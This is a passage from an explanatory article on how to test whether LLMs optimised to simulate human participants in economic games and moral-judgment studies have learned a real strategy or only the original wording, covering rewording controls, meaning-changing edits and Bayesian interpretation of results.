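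In a separate check, paraphrasing the prompts that set up the simulated participants moved scores by at most 8.8 points, compared with differences of more than 32 points between specifications. But adding demographic details to a blank specification improved the score by only 3.3 points on average, and an improvement that small could easily depend on wording.

A model might also recognise a study from its design, however the text is worded. After running the studies, Liu and colleagues asked the models whether they recognised the source and could name its authors or the type of experiment. They report results for two models:

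| Model | Side effects: recognised | Side effects: score | Trust game: recognised | Trust game: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

GPT OSS 120b reproduced the side-effect result almost perfectly, although it rarely identified the study. Both models usually recognised the trust game but failed to reproduce how people play it. Identifying a study therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for simulating its participants, though evidence from two models and two studies is suggestive at best. A model may also have learned how people usually answer a question about side effects without being able to identify the question's source.

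Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cover only part of the benchmark and preserve each study's structure, quantities and response options. The controls therefore can't rule out every way in which earlier exposure might affect the answers. A model that recognises the trust game by its rules, for example, could still recognise it in any faithful rewording.

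## What a fall under rewording shows, and what survival shows

If the level-k mixture loses nearly all its advantage over the baseline when a tester rewords the 11–20 game, the optimisation may have learned the original wording. The same fall could also have at least five other causes, and each needs its own control.

| Other cause of the fall | Control |
|---|---|
| The underlying model is sensitive to wording anyway | Run the baseline on every wording and compare gains |
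| The rewording changed the experiment | Compare the payoffs and have people audit the text |
| People would have changed their behaviour too | Collect human choices under the new wording |
| The scoring or other software failed | Score the replies by a second rule and read the failures |
| The strategy is intact, but the new wording does not trigger it | Add a neutral cue, or retrain briefly on a few rewordings |

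### Ruling out the simpler causes

Untuned models can react strongly to trivial changes. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Reversing the order in which the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma were listed cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. If a tuned version of that model fell by the same amount, the tuning would not have caused the drop. The retained gain accounts for this by comparing the optimised result with the baseline on each wording.

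That comparison is misleading if the new wording is so confusing that both models answer at random. Both would be equally far from the human choices, so the gain would be zero even if the optimised result contained a strategy that worked on any description the model could follow. Very poor scores for both models suggest this problem, and comprehension questions can confirm it.

Human reviewers can show whether a rewording changed the experiment, but only if they check for the right things. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers read 100 altered moral dilemmas. Both judged that every dilemma kept its central conflict, and 94% passed all the checks, including those for unintended changes and unnatural text. But some of the alterations deliberately added sentences that shifted the blame, so a rewording has to meet a stricter standard than keeping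 the central conflict.

If people would also have behaved differently under the new wording, the human data from the original wording are the wrong benchmark. Gao and colleagues recommend checking that a model's behaviour changes where people's does, and only there.

### When the software misreads a request

A failure in the surrounding software can look just like overfitting. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested agents that run a procurement project. The user asks for 15 steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions steps that the agent has already finished. The agent has to carry out each eligible step exactly once, and a single mistake fails the episode.

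The researchers gave the agent four levels of help, then had another model reword every request to carry out or repeat a step. The table shows the percentage of 64 episodes that succeeded with Qwen3-235B as the agent, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Help for the agent | Original requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41 | 50 |
| Accurate checklist | 62 | 61 |
| Instruction for each request | 92 | 58 |
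| Instruction, plus software that blocks wrong actions | 100 | 78 |

If we treat the instructions as an optimised result and the conversation alone as the baseline, rewording cuts the gain from 51 points to 8, a retained gain of 16%. The fall came from errors in the matcher, the component that chose the instructions by deciding which step each request referred to, though a tester might conclude that the agent had depended on the original phrasing. The matcher identified the correct step for every original request and for about 97.6% of the reworded ones. Nearly all its errors involved one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which replaced "place the main equipment order". The matcher linked this phrase to a neighbouring step, so the agent received an instruction that the step was blocked or already done, and did not carry it out.

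The matcher had to get 19 requests right in each episode, so even a small error rate could do a lot of damage. If errors were independent, a rate of 2.4% would affect about 37% of episodes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "the loss is the matcher's, not the model's", because the agent understood the same phrase when it had only the conversation. But the matcher is also a call to Qwen3-235B, so the same model evidently read the phrase correctly in one role and wrongly in another. A more precise conclusion is that the matching step failed.

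An earlier check by Zhang and colleagues only rotated the requests among phrasings they had already written, and it found almost no change. Only new phrasings exposed the fault. They also scored the episodes in two ways, because their main rule counts a completion code as an action even if the agent quotes it while refusing to act. Excluding such cases raised success with the conversation alone from 41% to 58% on the original requests. The agent with instructions still fell from 95% to 67% under rewording, so the scoring rule did not cause the fall.

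### A strategy that the new wording does not trigger

A frozen test doesn't change the optimised result, so whatever the optimisation learned is still there after the rewording, but the new words may fail to trigger it. Research on forgetting shows that a model can seem to lose an ability it still has. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of training on another. After the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old data, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, which suggests that it had kept the knowledge.

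Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that lost facts can partly return without retraining on them. Training on new facts moved the model's internal representations of the old ones in a common direction. This shift hid the old facts but mostly preserved the differences between them.

A tester could retrain both the optimised result and the baseline on a few reworded descriptions, then test them on others. If the optimised result regains its old score with far fewer examples than the baseline needs to reach that score, the optimisation probably taught it something beyond the wording.

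A mixture of prompts has no parameters to retrain, but a cue might restore its performance. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) restored performance on earlier tasks by adding a suffix that contained no information about the task. The tester should give the baseline the same cue, and the cue should avoid the original vocabulary. Adding the phrase "money request game" would prove little, because a mixture that had learned only that phrase would recover too.

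With open-weight models, the tester can also examine internal representations. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks two probabilities through a model's reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma: that the opponent always cooperates, and that the model will defect. If a rewording changed the model's choice but not its estimate of the opponent, the model would have identified the situation correctly but failed to apply its usual response.

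Someone who wants forecasts may not care whether the strategy is missing or the new wording just fails to trigger it, since a strategy that needs a particular phrase is of little use when somebody else describes the experiment. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because adding a cue can help only if the strategy has been learned.

### How far a fall should shift the odds

The controls matter because a fall is strong evidence of surface learning only if it would rarely happen otherwise. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

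odds after the fall = odds before × P(fall | surface learning) / P(fall | strategy learning).

Suppose the tester starts by thinking it equally likely that the optimisation learned the wording or learned a strategy. The figures here are invented. A fall has a probability of 0.9 if the optimisation learned the wording and 0.3 if it learned a strategy, because a fall can have other causes. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a fall raises the probability that it learned the wording from 50% to 75%. If the tester subtracts the baseline's fall, ordinary prompt sensitivity no longer counts, which might cut 0.3 to 0.1. The ratio is then 9, and the probability rises to 90%.

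The final probability also depends on the starting one. A tester with good reason to put the probability of surface learning at only 20% before the test would end at 43% without the baseline and 69% with it.

Studies of untuned models can help replace the invented 0.3. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the agents were told. These are small models, and each altered version had only about ten runs, so falls might be more or less common in a real test.

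A second fall would justify multiplying the odds by 9 again only if its other possible causes were independent of the first fall's. If the same faulty matcher or scoring rule handles every rewording, ten falls may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### Surviving without a strategy

With the same figures, survival has a probability of 0.1 under surface learning and 0.9 under strategy learning. This would make a strategy 90% likely if those were the only two explanations, but some results depend on neither the wording nor a strategy.

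A model may recognise a famous experiment in any wording and reproduce the published results. When Gao and colleagues asked older models to write out the instructions of the beauty contest game, another test of level-k reasoning, the models succeeded 75–100% of the time, compared with close to zero for the 11–20 game. Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment is an imperfect control, because in Bin Tareaf's study the answers did not predict how the models behaved. Using an experiment with no published results to remember is a better control.

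An optimised result can also survive rewording by ignoring the description, as the always-pick prompts would. Or it may survive because it trained on many wordings and learned to handle those specific ones, as the household agents of Aissi and colleagues partly did.

Even with held-out wordings, a result that survives rewording has been tested only against changes to the features that the rewordings vary. Bin Tareaf had groups of 24 agents play a game in which randomly paired agents each propose one of ten names, and a convention forms once nearly all the pairs match. Six models formed a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point that the measure could detect. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, five of these models still formed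 a convention but took 75 to 129 interactions. The original design varied the presentation in other ways but never changed the order of the names, so those variations could not have revealed its effect.

Survival also provides little evidence about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur includes no proposed mechanisms of human cognition, so predicting behaviour in more and more experiments won't make it a theory of the mind.

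### Edits that should change the answer

A model that ignores the description passes every rewording test, so the tester also needs edits that a good model has to respond to. A *meaning-changing edit* is a small wording change that alters the correct or expected behaviour. In the 11–20 game, changing "one shekel less" to "one shekel more" would reward players for going above their opponent instead of below.

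Pairing the two kinds of test has a precedent in software engineering, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted for language models. The paper distinguishes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the answer, from directional expectation tests, where an edit should move the answer in a known direction. Neither requires the tester to know the right answer in advance.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to models that score how well a caption fits an image. If s(c) is the score of a correct caption c, c′ is a paraphrase and c† is a version with the wrong object, colour or number, the two main measures are

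invariance error = average of |s(c) − s(c′)|,

sensitivity = average of s(c) − s(c†).

A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its sensitivity would also be zero because it couldn't tell a right caption from a wrong one.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) made such an edit to the prisoner's dilemma by swapping the payoffs of "cooperate" and "defect". One prompt named the game. Another omitted the name but kept the prisoners and the two action names. A neutral prompt described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars instead of years in prison. The table shows how often two models from 2024 defected, or chose Y, in the first round when they reasoned before answering. Each figure comes from about 20 runs.

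| Prompt | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, flipped | Mistral-Nemo, standard | Mistral-Nemo, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name removed | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Neutral | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |

The flip swaps the two actions exactly, so a player who relied only on the payoffs and defected with probability p in the standard game would defect with probability 1 − p in the flipped one. Both models came fairly close to this with the neutral prompt. When the prompt named the game, they kept cooperating, and their reasoning cited tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating.

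Cooperating is the right choice for a selfish player in the flipped game, because it leads to a shorter sentence whatever the other player does. But a selfish player would defect under the standard payoffs. The models made the same choice in both games, which is the evidence that they ignored the payoffs.

A rewording test on the standard game would not have revealed that GPT-4o was evidently using the payoffs with one prompt and not with the other. Its behaviour barely changed, with defection in 0% of runs with the original prompt and 5% with the neutral one. The tester should therefore apply each meaning-changing edit to several wordings, not only to the original.

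Newer models have similar trouble with familiar problems. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models well-known riddles and altered versions that resembled riddles but contained no trick. The models still looked for a trick in about half of their attempts at the altered versions. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out the answer to an altered maths problem, −1, then kept reasoning and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem.

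A model may fail to respond to an edit for reasons other than remembering the answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed examples from linguistics puzzles and found answers that could not have come from the remaining text. The models might have remembered the published solutions or fallen back on patterns from widely spoken languages. The study suggests using paraphrases and newly written puzzles to distinguish these explanations, so removal tests and rewording tests can help to interpret each other.

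### Shaming an elder and shaving one

When a model simulates human participants, the expected response to an edit has to come from people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 30 moral scenarios. One edit changed a person's reason for cutting off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the edited scenarios, from −4 for extremely unethical to 4 for extremely ethical. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

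Across all the scenarios, the edits changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur's average was close to Llama's, so its training on human choices made little difference here. Schröder and colleagues call their edits rewordings, but a model that gave both versions the same rating would fail their test, even though that is the correct response to a rewording that keeps the meaning.

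The study also shows that a good fit to familiar items can easily mislead. On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. But people had rated all of these scenarios either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a model could get a high correlation just by separating good acts from bad ones. On the edited scenarios, where many human ratings were near the middle, Centaur's correlation was 0.61 and Llama's was 0.64. Some of the edits are strange, such as a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", though the instructions warned both people and models that odd wording was not an error. People also disagreed more about the edited scenarios.

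A graded series of edits can show what a model responds to, not just that it responds. Bin Tareaf offered each model between 10 and 50 points out of 100 in an ultimatum game. Under a changed rule, a player who refused got 40 points, so one who wanted the most points would refuse any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models did this consistently, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which resembles the human habit of refusing less than about a third. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Average refusal rates would have hidden these differences.

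### Reading the two tests together

| | Responds to meaning-changing edits as expected | Does not respond as expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its gain under rewording** | Evidence of an underlying strategy, within the wordings and edits tested | It recognises the experiment or ignores the description |
| **Loses its gain under rewording** | It uses the content, but only when familiar wording triggers it | It probably learned the wording, if the controls rule out other causes |

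The always-pick mixture belongs in the top right, since it would give the same answers after any change. The invented prompt that gives a little over a third whenever the text mentions a dictator game belongs in the bottom left. It responds correctly when the sum changes from $20 to $5, but only if the words "dictator game" appear.

Extending the Bayesian example shows why both tests are needed. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that the optimised result learned the wording, learned a strategy or ignores the description. The invented probabilities of surviving a rewording are 0.1, 0.9 and 1 respectively, and the invented probabilities of responding correctly to an edit are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.05.

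| | Before testing | After surviving a rewording | After also responding to an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the wording | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| Learned a strategy | 33% | 45% | 91% |
| Ignores the description | 33% | 50% | 6% |

Survival alone almost eliminates surface learning but leaves a strategy less likely than not. Responding to the edit does most of the remaining work.

A model can also belong in different cells for different versions of one game. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models from 2026 on matching pennies, in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice. In equilibrium, that player picks each option half the time, even if the prize for matching on one of them rises. When the two prizes were equal, the models reasoned about the game and then nearly always picked whichever option came first in the text. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies.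 Because Foster had listed each option first in half the prompts, Gemma 4 picked each one exactly 50% of the time, which looks like equilibrium play. The effect of order showed only when the results were separated by wording.

When one prize was four times the other, the models chose the option with the larger prize in 95–99.7% of replies, so the payoffs now outweighed the order. By the standards of game theory this is an error, but 96% of people had done the same in an earlier experiment. The tester therefore has to decide before the test whether the model is supposed to imitate people or play the equilibrium, because that determines which response to an edit is "as expected".

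### Whether strategy and description can be separated

Someone could object that the distinction is ill-defined. A language model receives only text, so it receives the payoffs as words and digits, just like the cover story. Any strategy it has must be a way of responding to words. Schröder and colleagues similarly argue that, since models train on text, researchers should expect them to generalise to similar sequences of words rather than to similar meanings. If so, there may be no strategy separate from the description for a test to find.

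The test doesn't need to find one inside the model. Let W be a stated set of wordings of one experiment, f₀ the original wording and G(f) the gain on wording f. The optimised result is invariant over W, within a tolerance ε, if

|G(f) − G(f₀)| ≤ ε for every f in W.

Anyone with the model and the wordings can measure this. "It learned a strategy" can then mean that the result stays the same across the wordings in W and responds as expected to a stated set of edits. The claim is always relative to those wordings and edits, and one new wording could overturn it.

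Psychologists deal with a similar problem when they compare groups of people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that a test has *measurement invariance* if its items measure the same thing in each group. A common model is

score on item i = aᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise.

Full invariance requires the whole equation to match across groups. A weaker form requires only λᵢ to match, so an item can be harder for one group as long as it reflects the trait equally well in both groups. The retained gain similarly allows for wordings that are harder for both models.

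The evidence is mixed on the claim that models respond only to similar words. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the moral scenarios fit it well. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings moved by more than a point after edits of a few words, but in *Brittlebench* it lost no accuracy on average, even on its worst set of paraphrases. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) examined models' internal representations of pairs such as a request to describe the hunting behaviour of cats and a request to describe their sleeping behaviour. Overall, the representations distinguished such changes of meaning from paraphrases that altered equally few words, though less well when the edit swapped one named thing for another. A model may still fail to use that information when it makes a decision.

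The objection has more force when testers disagree about what belongs in W. In Ong's flipped game, one tester might treat "cooperate" as an arbitrary label, so that exchanging the labels only rewords the standard game. Another might argue that the word tells players what others are likely to do, so exchanging the labels changes the information in the experiment. The two testers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the models had overfit to the wording. Stating W before the test at least makes clear which claim the results support.
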